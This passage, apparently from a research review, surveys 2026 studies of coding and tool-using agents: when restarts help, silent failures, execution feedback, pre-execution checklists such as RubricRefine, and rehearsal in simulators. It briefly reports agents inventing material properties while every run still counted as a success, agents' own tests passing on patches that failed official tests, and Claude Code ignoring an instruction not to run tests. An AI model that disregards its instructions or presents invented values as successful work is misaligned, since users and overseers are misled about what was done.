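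Jain and Vedam also studied real runs, using 19 bug reports from the mathematics library SymPy. Their simplest policy gave the agent 30 model calls and started afresh if it had not fixed the bug after 16. On the first seven bugs, this appeared to raise the success rate of GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.29 points, from 82.86 to 85.14 per cent. The whole gain came from one bug, on which one of five attempts failed and was still running at call 16. The other four had succeeded early enough to suggest that a restart would work 80 per cent of the time. Averaged over the seven bugs, an 80 per cent chance of rescuing one attempt in five on a single bug adds 2.29 points.

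The same rule lowered a DeepSeek model's success rate on the same bugs from 68.57 to 26.29 per cent. DeepSeek worked more slowly and often reached its fix after call 16, so the restart ended runs that were about to succeed. Over all 19 bugs, the rule made almost no difference to Luna (−0.21 points). The researchers also compared restarting with continuing at given moments on individual bugs. None of the 103 comparisons showed that either was better, but five attempts per bug were too few for their strict test, so restarts may still help on particular bugs.

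Restarting an agent may help or harm, depending on when it is done. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates a coding agent's chance of success after each step. In calculations from these estimates, restarting at the best point raised expected success from 44 to 57 per cent, while always restarting at step 10 lowered it by seven percentage points. The decisive mistake was usually a wrong diagnosis, often made during a seemingly harmless step such as reading a file. A monitor that waits for a failed test may therefore react several steps late.

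*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) makes the best case for a learned monitor. Its monitor predicts at each step whether the run will fail, and after an alarm the new attempt can reuse code edits from the abandoned one. According to *Continue or Restart?* (2026), the system saved 14.6 to 20.4 per cent of tokens with four coding agents, at a setting meant to stop no more than 5 per cent of runs that would have succeeded. The savings were on work in a code repository, which the harness can restore to its earlier state, unlike a booked flight.

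### Failures that give no signal

Any correction requires some sign that a run is going wrong. *SimuHome* (2025), which tests agents in a simulated smart home, supplied that sign for 85 scheduling tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed. A simulated user told the agent that a device was not in the expected state, and the agent then repaired 52 of the tasks, or 61 per cent. The paper calls this set-up unrealistic because it assumes that something detects every failure as soon as it happens. In terms of the expected-value model, the test measures *r* with *n* fixed at 1.

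Many mistakes produce no error. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies them using 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen. It distinguishes immediate failures, which block the next action, from latent failures, which let the plan continue. If a robot tries to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge, the action fails and the robot can correct itself. If it slices raw chicken and then prepares salad on the same unwashed board, every action succeeds. The contamination becomes apparent only after the meal, and no later step can remove it from the salad.

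The simulator tracked such hidden changes as it executed each plan. Depending on the model, 29 to 56 per cent of plans contained a latent failure, and 20 to 45 per cent contained one that no later action could undo. Using GPT-5.4, the researchers compared agents that wrote the whole plan in advance against ReAct agents, which see the result of each action before choosing the next.

| Method (GPT-5.4) | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Irreversible failures per plan | Plans with no failure |
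|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13% |
| Step by step with feedback (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Whole plan in advance, with foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54% |

Feedback almost eliminated immediate failures, but latent ones rose by nearly 80 per cent. Lu and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra actions the agent took while replanning, each of which was another chance to contaminate something or leave an appliance on. An agent that judges its progress by error messages would therefore overestimate how well it was doing.

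The foresight method is a prompt. Before committing to an action, the model must predict what the action will change, check for hazards and revise the action if it finds one. This all happens before execution, and it required about one twenty-fifth as much model use as ReAct. Almost half of the plans still contained a failure.

The comparison is a little unfair to step-by-step correction because it doesn't include an agent that receives feedback and is also told to check for hazards. Much of the foresight prompt's benefit comes from that instruction. When the researchers tested the parts of the prompt separately, telling the model to check for hazards halved latent failures (to 0.55 per plan), while telling it to track the state of the kitchen did not reduce them (1.13). The comparison still shows that feedback alone is no substitute for the hazard check.

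### Where runs are cheap and reversible

If a failed run does no harm, *H* drops out and a retry is worth allowing whenever *r* exceeds *c*/*V*. Failed engineering simulations do almost no harm. In *PDE-Agents*, Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen (2026) built agents that set up simulations of how heat spreads through an object. The simulations use the finite-element method, which divides the object into small pieces for the calculation. A simulation took 2.49 seconds on average, and a bad one wasted little more than computer time.

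The agents succeeded at the first try on 85.4 per cent of tasks, and the paper credits retries with raising the final success rate to 97.8 per cent. But the first figure covers 421 tasks, while the second covers 1,369 simulation runs, 805 of which came from an automated sweep through different settings. Counted by task, another 10.3 per cent succeeded after a further solver call or a debugging step, which brings the total to 95.7 per cent. The agents failed once on the remaining 4.3 per cent and did not try again. Correction therefore led to success on about 70 per cent of the tasks that failed at first, and it took only a few seconds of computing.

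In a separate test of 50 tasks, one automatic retry cut failures from 12 to 3. The retry ran only if the first attempt had ended early without producing a simulation run. This kind of retry is safe almost anywhere, because the first attempt leaves nothing to duplicate or undo. A booking agent could follow the same rule and retry freely until it makes its first purchase.

Restarting an agent after an error can even use less energy per success than resuming or rolling back. In one experiment in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent received a malformed reply early in each of 30 tasks. It reached 28 correct goals with a full restart, compared with 22 or 23 when it resumed or rolled back. The restart used 1,319 joules per success, compared with 1,437 to 1,914 for the other options.

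Even when retrying is easy, errors can go unnoticed. Adhikari and colleagues gave their agents ten tasks with fictional materials whose properties appeared only in the system's knowledge base. When the agents had no access to it, they completed all ten simulations by inventing the properties. For one material, they set the thermal conductivity up to 2,080 times too low, and in one simulation the peak temperature came out 949 degrees too high. The software counted every run as a success, so nothing prompted a retry.

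Program repair should favour correction even more, because an agent can run the code, read the error and revise its patch in a disposable copy of the project. Self-Debug had already shown gains from this kind of feedback on short programs. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this feedback helps agents fix bugs in real repositories. On 100 bugs from each of the benchmarks SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, they compared agents that could run code without limit with agents told not to run the project's tests or scripts. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2.

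| Agent and benchmark | Bugs fixed, execution banned | Bugs fixed, execution unlimited | Tokens saved by the ban | Time saved by the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 64% | 56% | 48% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 67% | 62% | 54% |
| Codex, Lite | 74% | 73% | 14% | 8% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 75% | 1% | 0% |

On average, execution added 1.25 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It more than doubled the token count and roughly doubled the time for Claude Code. The increases were small for Codex. Across these two agents and a weaker open-source one, execution turned 29 failures into successes and 24 successes into failures.

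Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction and tried to run a test. When the researchers blocked test commands in software, it fixed 63 per cent of the Verified bugs, four percentage points fewer than with unlimited execution. However, 100 bugs per benchmark are too few to rule out a real benefit of a few points. If the true gain is 1.25 points and failed tests do no harm, execution is worth its cost when a fixed bug is worth more than 80 times the extra cost per task.

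The agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether a patch worked. Lin and colleagues looked at bugs that an agent failed to fix both with and without running code, counting only cases where it had tested its patch. At least one of the agent's tests passed in 81 per cent of these cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex. The patches failed the official tests, which were run only after the agent had finished.

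## Checking and repairing a program before it runs

In RubricRefine, which LeVine and colleagues built for single-attempt deployment, a language model checks a draft program against a checklist for that task and repairs what fails. On a benchmark of multi-tool tasks, this raised the average success rate from 62 to 86 per cent. But the checklist comes from the tools' documentation, and when the documentation was wrong, the method did more harm than good.

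### The method step by step

A single language model writes the checklist (the "rubric"), writes the program and, as the verifier, grades the program against the checklist. The method needs no training, so it works with a new set of tools as soon as their documentation is available.

1. **Checklist.** The model reads the instruction and the name, signature and description of each tool. It then writes a list of narrow checks for this task. The list stays the same for all later drafts.
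2. **Draft.** The model writes a program.
3. **Score.** The verifier reads the program without running it. It marks each item as a pass or a fail, gives reasons, lists the most important repairs and assigns a score from 1 to 10.
4. **Repair.** The model receives the task, the documentation, the checklist, the last draft and the verifier's feedback, and writes a new draft. It has to fix the critical failures first.
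5. **Stop.** The loop ends when a draft scores 10, when two rounds in a row fail to beat the best score so far, or after five rounds.
6. **Execute.** The draft with the highest score runs once.

A draft that lacks a required call can score at most 4. If the main calls are there but a critical check fails, for example because an argument is wrong or the calls are in the wrong order, the draft can score at most 7. Scores of 8 and 9 are for drafts with only minor faults, and a 10 requires every critical item to pass. These limits are instructions in the verifier's prompt, so the model can misapply them. The procedure runs the best draft even if its score is low, and whether an agent should act on such a draft is a separate decision.

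The checks fall into four groups. The last column gives invented examples of the mistakes each group would look for in a travel program.

| Kind of check | What the verifier looks for | A mistake it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice | The program uses the documented tool for each job | It adds up the prices itself although a budget tool exists |
| Call signature | Argument names, their number and the form of the call match the documentation | It passes `town=` where the documentation has `location=` |
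| Data provenance | Every value comes from the task or from an earlier tool's result | It fills in a guessed arrival time instead of the one on the ticket |
| Output contract | The final value has the form that the task asks for | It prints a sentence where the task asks for a single total |

The "-pool" example illustrates the loop. The tool's signature is `book_hotel(location, *preferences)`, where the asterisk lets a call include any number of preferences. The first draft passes "-pool" as one of them, apparently to exclude hotels with a pool, but the documentation doesn't describe using a minus sign this way. Python raises no exception because "-pool" is a valid string. Depending on how the tool matches preferences, it might ignore the string or find no hotels.

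The verifier marks the argument as a failure and suggests asking only for a gym, then filtering out the hotels with a pool. The second draft does this, scores 10 and runs. The repair assumes that `book_hotel`, despite its name, returns hotels to choose from. If the function reserved a room immediately, filtering afterwards would be too late. A checklist for a live booking system would also have to check which calls commit the user to something.

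### Errors that raise no exception

According to LeVine and colleagues, a program that picks the wrong tool, invents a value or returns the wrong kind of result usually finishes normally, and only an immediate type mismatch in a call reliably raises an error. They call these silent failures "silent contract violations", where the contract is a tool's documented requirements and guarantees.

In one example, an agent has to decode "4d4f5252", a message whose letters were shifted forward by two places and then converted to hexadecimal. The agent should convert the code to letters, giving MORR, and then shift each letter back by two, giving KMPP. The first draft of the program did these steps in the opposite order. Both calls were valid and the program printed a string, but the string was wrong. The verifier's checklist included the order of the steps, so the draft scored 3 out of 10. The next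 draft had the steps in the right order and scored 10.

An agent that learned from execution would have had no evidence of a mistake. Even if it had inspected the output, a wrong string of letters would hardly have looked suspicious, because the correct answer is not a word either.

### Accuracy on M3ToolEval

The main experiment used 48 tasks from M3ToolEval in four families: travel planning, message decoding, DNA sequences and trade calculations. Seven models each attempted every task ten times with each method. A task counted as solved if the program's output matched the correct answer.

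| Method | What it does | Mean success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Writes one program and runs it | 62% | 46–74% |
| Best-of-N | Writes five programs and runs the one it rates highest | 62% | 51–75% |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and rewrites its program in free-form text | 64% | 60–71% |
| Best-of-N with task checklist | Writes five programs and runs the one with the best checklist score | 69% | 50–77% |
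| Self-Debug | Runs its program and repairs it after an error | 74% | 65–79% |
| RubricRefine, fixed checklist | Repairs its program against the same general checklist for every task | 78% | 73–83% |
| RubricRefine | Repairs its program against a checklist for the task | 86% | 84–88% |

RubricRefine had the highest score on every model and beat the single pass in all 70 matched trials. The trials repeat the same 48 tasks, so they show that the result is stable on those tasks but not whether it carries over to others. Nearly all of the gain came from the first repair, and about 90 per cent of tasks were finished within two rounds. RubricRefine used about 34 times as many tokens as a single pass with GPT-4.1.

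Free-form criticism, as in Self-Refine, was much less useful. It lowered the success rate for five of the seven models and raised it for the two open-weight ones, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6 27B.

Self-Debug was the only method allowed to execute its drafts. It beat the single pass on every model, so execution feedback helped, but it still finished 12 percentage points behind a method that ran nothing until the end. LeVine and colleagues explain the gap by noting that their version of Self-Debug tried again only after an exception, and most of the wrong programs raised none. The result is therefore stronger evidence against relying on exceptions than against execution feedback in general, since an agent that examined every output might catch some of the errors that raise no exception.

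The gains varied widely by family. These are averages over the seven models:

| Family | Tasks | Single pass | RubricRefine | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 15 | 37% | 86% | 49 |
| Message decoding | 8 | 71% | 90% | 19 |
| DNA sequences | 8 | 72% | 88% | 16 |
| Trade calculations | 17 | 74% | 82% | 8 |

The 15 travel tasks account for almost two thirds of the total improvement. They need three coordinated calls, with results from one call going into the next, while the trade tasks are mostly arithmetic. LeVine and colleagues conclude that the method helps in proportion to how much the tools depend on one another. The results for the four OpenAI models fit this conclusion well. These models gained 41 to 48 points on travel and almost nothing on trade, although they failed about a quarter of the trade tasks and so had room to improve.

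Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, gained less on travel (6 points) than on trade (27 points). It already solved 73 per cent of the travel tasks in a single pass, whereas the two open-weight models, which gained about 80 points on travel, had started at 3 per cent. The gain therefore seems to depend at least as much on how much room a model has to improve on a task family as on the links between the tools.

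The 86 per cent figure may also be optimistic for unfamiliar tools, because RubricRefine's long prompts refer to tools in the benchmark by name. For instance, they give valid and invalid ways of calling `book_hotel`, and use `caesar_decode` with a shift of two as an example of a correct call. Someone with different tools would start without this tailored advice. The single-pass baseline received the same instructions for writing programs, which makes the comparison fairer, but not the ones for building and scoring the checklist.

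### Which parts produce the gain

The version with a fixed checklist separates the benefit of having a structured list from the benefit of tailoring it to the task. It uses the same loop, pass-or-fail format and scoring as the full method, but its checks are general ones that apply to any task. It reached 78 per cent, compared with 64 for Self-Refine and 86 for the full method, so most of the advantage over free-form criticism comes from having a structured list at all. Tailoring the list added 4 to 12 points, depending on the model.

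Repairing one draft also worked better than choosing among several. Scoring five separate drafts against the task's checklist and running the best one gave 69 per cent, 17 points less than repairing a single draft. Choosing among drafts cannot help if all five are wrong. On the travel tasks, Gemma's single drafts were almost never right, but repairing them with the checklist could produce a program it would not have written unprompted.

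The researchers removed one group of checks at a time from all the prompts and repeated the test on two models to find out which checks mattered.

| Checks removed | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Call signature | 76.7% | 73.8% |
| Tool choice | 81.3% | 72.5% |
| Output contract | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| Data provenance | 84.0% | 85.4% |

Only the call-signature checks made a clear difference to both models. Tool-choice checks helped the weaker model a great deal but barely helped the stronger one, GPT-4o, perhaps because it could choose the right tool from the documentation alone. The other differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

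Removing the data provenance checks had no measurable effect, although they are the group most directly concerned with links between tools. This is slightly at odds with the explanation that the method works by catching broken links. The test measures what a group adds when the other three are still in place, so overlap with those groups or with other instructions in the prompts could explain the result.

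LeVine and colleagues also tested a checker that used ordinary software instead of a language model to parse each program and compare its calls with the documented signatures. When they used its findings to guide repairs, four OpenAI models solved 70 to 73 per cent of the tasks, compared with 64 to 67 per cent in a single pass. This gain was about a third of RubricRefine's. When they instead used the checker's score to choose which of five drafts to run, success fell to between 54 and 57 per cent, below the single pass. A correctly formed call can still contain a wrong value, such as the wrong city. A more capable program analyser might do better, and since such a checker needs almost no computation, it could be worth using before the language model.

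A model may also approve its own mistakes, and in the main experiment the same model wrote and graded each program. A further test used GPT-4.1 as the writer and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the verifier. Success was 86.1 per cent over three trials, against 85.2 per cent when GPT-4.1 graded its own work. If self-approval had produced the gain, an outside verifier should have reduced it. But this is only one pairing, and the outside verifier was probably the more capable model, which could have hidden a small effect. The test also does not show whether a cheaper, weaker verifier would be good enough.

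### A checklist that asks for the wrong call

API-Bank, the second benchmark, requires one correct call at a given point in a conversation. There are few links between tools to check, so the researchers expected no benefit from RubricRefine. The single pass scored 72 per cent with all four models tested and RubricRefine scored 68 to 70, a slight drop that the researchers describe as flat.

In 69 per cent of the cases where the method spoiled a correct call, the checklist had pointed to the wrong function. In one recurring example, the user had changed a medical registration earlier in the conversation and now needed to cancel it. The agent's first draft correctly called `CancelRegistration`. The checklist was based on the whole conversation, with no indication of which step came next, and it led the agent to replace this call with `ModifyRegistration`. The fixed checklist, which named no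 particular functions, scored about the same as the single pass.

This error is more worrying on a live system than the average suggests, because both calls are valid and both change a real record. A verifier that enforces a mistaken requirement can turn a correct action into a harmful one, just as the critics described earlier could cause runs that were going well to fail.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when the documentation is wrong. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o, the researchers damaged the documentation in two ways without changing the tools. In one, they cut off the last quarter, half or three quarters of each tool's description but left its signature intact. In the other, they kept the descriptions but replaced every parameter name with a meaningless one, such as `arg0`.

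| Documentation | Single pass | RubricRefine | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 71.3% | 83.1% | +11.9 |
| Last 25% of descriptions missing | 37.7% | 59.2% | +21.5 |
| Last 50% missing | 36.5% | 55.0% | +18.5 |
| Last 75% missing | 35.2% | 56.0% | +20.8 |
| Wrong parameter names | 60.0% | 42.1% | −17.9 |

RubricRefine kept its advantage when the tool descriptions were shortened, probably because the intact signatures still showed how to call each tool. However, it was wrong on 41 to 45 per cent of the tasks, which is far too often for an agent that spends money.

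Wrong parameter names turned the advantage into a deficit of 17.9 percentage points. The checklist included the false names as requirements, and the repair loop then rewrote working calls to satisfy them. The scoring rules probably made this worse. For most tools, they require the documented names and fail calls that pass arguments by position, such as `rent_car("Lisbon", 3)`, which would have worked whatever the names were.

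A high score therefore means that the program agrees with the documentation, which may be out of date. LeVine and colleagues advise against approving a run on the score alone in such cases. They propose comparing the documented signatures with the tools' actual code before writing the checklist. They also suggest that an agent could hold back when the repaired program differs from the first draft, but they have tested neither idea. The first seems more practical, at least where the operator can see the code. The second would stop the agent in many of the cases where the method is most useful, since a successful repair also changes the draft.

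### What no reading of the program can reveal

Even complete documentation doesn't record the current state of the live system. A login may have expired, or the last room may have been booked while the agent was checking its draft. Documentation may also omit a tool's preconditions. In the Lisbon example, if the documentation gives the rental desk's opening hours, a checklist can require the program to compare them with the arrival time before it buys the ticket. If the hours are available only from the rental company's system, the verifier can pass a program that will fail at the third call.

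The tests also gave the agent only a handful of tools for each task. AppWorld has far more, but the agent received a selection relevant to its task. If a deployed agent had hundreds of similar tools, its main difficulty might be finding the right one, and no one has tested how well the method writes checklists for that. The researchers judged the checklists only by whether the final program worked, so it is unclear how often a checklist was complete and correct.

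Most of the models are well behind those of December 2026. Six of the seven are small or old, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. The seventh, Sonnet 4.6, scored highest in a single pass, at 74 per cent, and gained 14 points, compared with an average of 24. All seven ended up between 84 and 88 per cent. A current model that solves most of these tasks in its first draft would have less room to improve, and a mistaken checklist could spoil more correct programs.

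### Checking plans instead of programs

Other researchers check plans, rather than finished programs, before execution. PreFlect criticises a plan in ordinary language, TAPE searches a graph of possible plans, and researchers at Oracle use a checklist to examine whether each planned call could run. In their standard form, all three methods also use feedback during the run, so their main results do not apply to an agent that gets only one execution.

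| Method | Test and model | Comparison | Full method | Use of live feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricRefine | M3ToolEval, seven models | 62% (single pass) | 86% | None before or during the one execution |
| PreFlect | GAIA, GPT-4.1 | 46% (same agent without it) | 58% | Reads each result and can re-plan; 52% without re-planning |
| TAPE | Sokoban, GPT-4.1 mini | 17% (one plan, then step by step) | 46% | Re-plans after a surprise; 38% without re-planning |
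| Oracle's checklist | BFCL v3, GPT-5.4 | 94% (unchecked plan) | 94% | Reads each result and chooses the next call |

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, built their list of errors from experience. They had an agent attempt each practice question three times and kept the questions on which it both succeeded and failed. A language model compared the good and bad attempts and described what had gone wrong in the planning. After merging the descriptions and removing the overly specific ones, the researchers had three general errors:

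- The plan does not check a candidate answer against every condition in the task.
- The plan relies on a tool that is unsuited to the job.
- The plan takes the content of a source at face value or examines it too superficially.

Before the agent acts, a reviewer compares its plan with this list and revises it if necessary. The agent then works step by step, and any new plan it makes goes through the same review. On the 165 tasks of GAIA, which mostly involve research on the web, PreFlect raised the number solved from 76 to 96. Without re-planning, the agent solved 85, keeping a little under half of the gain. Even then, the agent read the result of each step before taking the next. A difference of nine tasks in one run of the benchmark could be partly luck.

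Without the list of errors, the full system solved only 83 tasks, even though it still reviewed its plans and could re-plan. This agrees with RubricRefine's finding that specific criteria work better than a general request for criticism. Unlike RubricRefine's checklists, the three errors are the same for every task.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows why the live feedback mattered. The agent had to explain a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed. It spent 14 steps on dead links and irrelevant searches before it decided to look for an archived copy. The review then revealed that the agent's tools could not retrieve the banner image, so the agent read the text of the archived page and found the answer. The review improved the second plan, but the agent needed the failed searches to learn that it needed a second plan. Learning from failed attempts is sensible when doing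 research, but not when making payments.

In *TAPE*, Jeong, Kim and Lee (2026) study tasks in which one mistake can make success impossible. Their clearest case is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can never pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. *TAPE* distinguishes planning errors, in which the agent chooses a move that makes the goal unreachable, from sampling errors, in which it chooses one move but writes another because text generation is partly random.

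Suppose a task takes *T* steps, and that the agent has a probability *p* of a planning error and *e* of a sampling error at each step. If every such error is fatal, the chance of success is at most

[(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)]^*T*

With *p* at 5 per cent, *e* at 2 per cent and 20 steps, this is about 24 per cent. TAPE tries to reduce both *p* and *e*. The model writes several complete plans, usually four. It merges situations that occur in more than one plan, producing a graph in which the agent can switch between plans. It also estimates how much of the budget each step would use and how good each outcome would be. A conventional optimisation program, the solver, then finds the best path within the budget. Finally, the software allows the model to write only the chosen action, which removes sampling errors.

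If each situation offers *d* different actions and the solver picks a workable one whenever there is one, the limit becomes

(1 − *p*^*d*)^*T*

With two actions per situation, the same example gives 95 per cent. This assumes that the model's errors on the two actions are independent, which is unlikely when one model proposes both. The measured improvement was much smaller. On Sokoban, planning errors fell from 51 per cent of the situations tested to 37 per cent. If the errors had been independent, just two options would have reduced them to about 26 per cent. Sampling errors fell from 8 per cent to zero.

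TAPE still raised the success rate to 46 per cent, from 5 per cent for a ReAct agent and 17 per cent for an agent with a single plan. Without re-planning, TAPE carried out its chosen path regardless of what happened and solved 38 per cent. That version comes closest to the single-attempt rule, and it did more than twice as well as the agent with a single plan. The standard errors are about five points, so the eight-point gain from re-planning is less certain than the gain from the whole method.

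Sokoban suits planning in advance because its rules are fixed and nothing moves unless the player moves it, whereas an airline's prices and available seats can change during the search. The quality of the graph, which the language model builds, also limits the solver. When Jeong and colleagues increased the number of plans from four to eight, performance fell, possibly because the model could no longer merge them consistently.

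*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an agent's calls can run at all. A prefix, the part of a run up to a given call, is executable if the system accepts every call in it. The paper's checklist for executability has five conditions: each tool exists and has valid arguments, values from earlier steps are available, the agent has gathered the information it needs, each tool's preconditions hold, and the planned changes are compatible with the state of the system. A verifier can reject up to five plans, and an agent then acts with the approved plan as guidance.

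On 200 tasks from BFCL v3, a test of multi-step tool use, GPT-5.4 completed 94 per cent with an unchecked plan. The system accepted every call in only 47 per cent of the runs, but the agent usually recovered from rejected calls. With the checklist, the share of runs without a rejected call doubled to 94 per cent, while the share of completed tasks stayed at 94 per cent.

The checklist did not increase the number of tasks completed, but it could matter a great deal under the single-attempt rule. In code mode, a rejected call normally raises an exception, which stops the program unless the model has written code to handle it. If the first rejected call had ended each run, the agent would have completed about 47 per cent of the tasks with an unchecked plan and 94 per cent with a checked one. These figures are only a rough guide, because the agent in the experiment saw each result before choosing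 its next call. An agent writing a whole program would not see those results and might make more mistakes.

The checklist also differs from RubricRefine in that it targets rejected calls, which are visible and often leave the system unchanged. RubricRefine targets silent errors, such as booking a flight to the wrong city, where the call runs normally. An agent that acts only once needs protection against both kinds of failure.

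The benefit disappeared in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, where the agent talks to a customer while it works. GPT-5.4 had every call accepted in 93 per cent of runs with or without the checklist. When the checked and unchecked agents started from the same plan, the difference was 0.6 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 had little room for improvement. Llama 4 Maverick had plenty, but its share of runs with every call accepted fell from 60 to 51 per cent with the checklist. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan made in advance goes out of date as the customer replies and the records change, but they did not test this.

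## Rehearsing the task in a simulator before the live run

In a rehearsal, a simulator predicts the reply to each call the agent writes, which a checklist that rejects badly formed calls cannot do. The agent uses each prediction to choose its next call and continues until the simulated task ends. It can then start over and try something else. For the Lisbon trip, it might rehearse a morning flight, an evening flight and a different rental company, and find that only the morning flight lands before the rental desk closes. It would then send the airline only the calls for the plan it chose.

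The value of a rehearsal depends on where its predictions come from. A language model can make them without consulting the real system, make them after looking up facts in that system, or leave them to ordinary software.

### EnvACE: rehearse, evaluate, summarise

In *EnvACE*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, EnvACE-8B, to play both the agent and its environment. During training, the model wrote a tool call, then the tool's reply, then the next call, without using any real tools. Both roles received the same reward, which depended on whether the task succeeded.

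1. **Start.** The history of rehearsals is empty, and the operator sets the number of rehearsals, *N*.
2. **Set the context.** In parallel mode, every rehearsal starts from the task alone. In sequential mode, each one also receives all earlier rehearsals and the feedback on them.
3. **Rehearse.** The agent writes calls and a rehearsal model writes the replies until the imagined task ends.
4. **Evaluate.** The agent marks the rehearsal 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect), explains any mistakes and suggests a revision.
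5. **Store.** The rehearsal and its feedback go into the history. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until there are *N* rehearsals.
6. **Summarise.** The agent condenses the history into one recommendation, with reasons. Its instructions are to be conservative and not to offer alternatives.
7. **Execute.** The agent carries out the task once in the benchmark's environment, with the recommendation in its prompt.
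8. **Score.** The benchmark's official evaluator scores this execution only.

Following its prompt, the rehearsal model first checks that the call has the right format, names an available tool and has valid arguments, and returns an error if not. These checks resemble RubricRefine's call-signature checks. If the call passes, the model reuses the result of a similar earlier call or generates "a reasonable execution result". A rehearsal can therefore catch a missing argument fairly reliably, but any fares or opening hours it returns may be made up.

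In one example, a customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules forbid. EnvACE rehearsed the change, predicted that it would fail and looked up the reservation instead, while two comparison agents sent the forbidden request.

Xu and colleagues tested the procedure on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL, the tool-use test. EnvACE-8B always carried out the final execution, but the rehearsal model was either EnvACE-8B or Qwen3-8B, the model from which they had trained it. These are the results with two rehearsals:

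| Rehearsal model | Mode | τ²-Bench | BFCL multi-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No rehearsal | 31.4% | 41.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Parallel | 32.2% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Sequential | 31.0% | 38.8% | 34.9% |
| EnvACE-8B | Parallel | 38.0% | 43.9% | 40.9% |
| EnvACE-8B | Sequential | 34.8% | 42.3% | 38.5% |

With EnvACE-8B in both roles, the BFCL score rose from 42.1 per cent with one parallel rehearsal to 49.5 per cent with five. In sequential mode, it rose from 40.1 to 45.3 per cent. On τ²-Bench, adding rehearsals raised the score from 31.9 to 40.6 per cent in parallel mode and from 31.8 to 38.4 per cent in sequential mode. Rehearsing with the original model was useless or slightly harmful, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

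With a single rehearsal, the parallel and sequential modes are the same procedure, because there is no earlier rehearsal to pass on. Their BFCL scores, each from one run of the benchmark, still differ by two points, which gives an idea of how much chance affects these results. The gain from five parallel rehearsals is much larger than that difference, but the gain from two is only two points. Parallel mode did better than sequential mode on both benchmarks at the largest number of rehearsals. One possible reason is that a sequential rehearsal can pick up invented details from earlier ones.

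Rehearsal lowered the score on one group of BFCL tasks, in which the user leaves out information that a function call needs. EnvACE solved 35 per cent of these tasks without rehearsal and 26 to 31 per cent with two rehearsals. The agent should ask for the missing information, but a simulator that produces plausible replies may let the rehearsal continue without it.

During the live run, the EnvACE agent can still correct course because it reads each real reply before choosing its next call. Even with five rehearsals, it failed about half of the BFCL tasks. Xu and colleagues have not tested the method on models larger than eight billion parameters.

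### Reading the real system while imagining changes

A simulator could avoid inventing opening hours by looking them up. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) built one that is allowed to read the real system but not write to it. They designed it for company workspaces that are too large or too private to copy. An agent cannot try 16 plans in the real workspace, because a file deleted by one plan would be missing for the others.

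For each imagined action, the simulator can make up to six read-only requests, such as opening a file or querying a database. It chooses each request after seeing the result of the last. It can also run a short Python program to work out the reply, which avoids copying errors in long tables. Because nothing changes in the real system, the simulator has to keep track of imagined changes. For example, the real calendar will still show a meeting that the agent cancelled in the rehearsal.

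The agent rehearses *N* candidate courses of action in this way, the simulator scores them, and the agent carries out the best one on the real system. The main comparison was with SIMIA, a simulator that predicts each reply in a single step from a fixed description of the system. Reading raised success over SIMIA by an average of 40.07 percentage points across three models and three benchmarks. It also beat a model trained specifically to simulate environments by 12.36 points in the one case where such a model was available.

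The table pools the results for GPT-5.4 on τ-bench (customer service), AppWorld and OfficeBench (documents, spreadsheets and email). The last two columns show what the agent achieved when it could act in the test environment and see real replies.

| Benchmark | Fixed description, 16 candidates | Reading simulator, 16 candidates | Same, four predictions per step | One live run, step by step | Best of 16 live runs |
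|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 23% | 79% | 89% | 64% | 95% |
| AppWorld | 13% | 65% | 78% | 72% | 94% |
| OfficeBench | 16% | 53% | 59% | 48% | 62% |

Without access to the records, rehearsal did far worse than simply acting. With access, it beat an ordinary live run on two of the benchmarks. On AppWorld, it did worse than an ordinary live run until the simulator combined four predictions for each step. A rehearsal therefore has to be fairly accurate to replace live feedback, even when the agent can compare 16 candidates.

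In a further test, most of the improvement remained when the simulator had to choose its six read requests in advance. Averaged over the eight groups of tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 20 per cent with the fixed description, 56 per cent with requests chosen in advance and 66 per cent when each request could depend on the previous one. The benefit of adapting the requests grew with difficulty, from 5 percentage points on the easiest AppWorld tasks to 16 on the hardest.

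Li and colleagues explain this with a chain of look-ups. A customer record may name an account, the account may name a policy, and the policy may contain the exception that decides the outcome. Suppose there are *D* such steps, each pointing to one of *K* possible records. Following the chain takes at most *D* + 1 reads. A simulator that chooses its reads in advance needs at least

(1 − *δ* − 1/*β*) × *K*^*D*

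where *δ* is the error rate it may have and *β* is the length of the answer in bits. With three steps, ten options at each, a 10 per cent error rate and a 100-bit answer, that is 4 reads against 890. This is a worst case, and the advantage disappears when the task itself names the record that matters.

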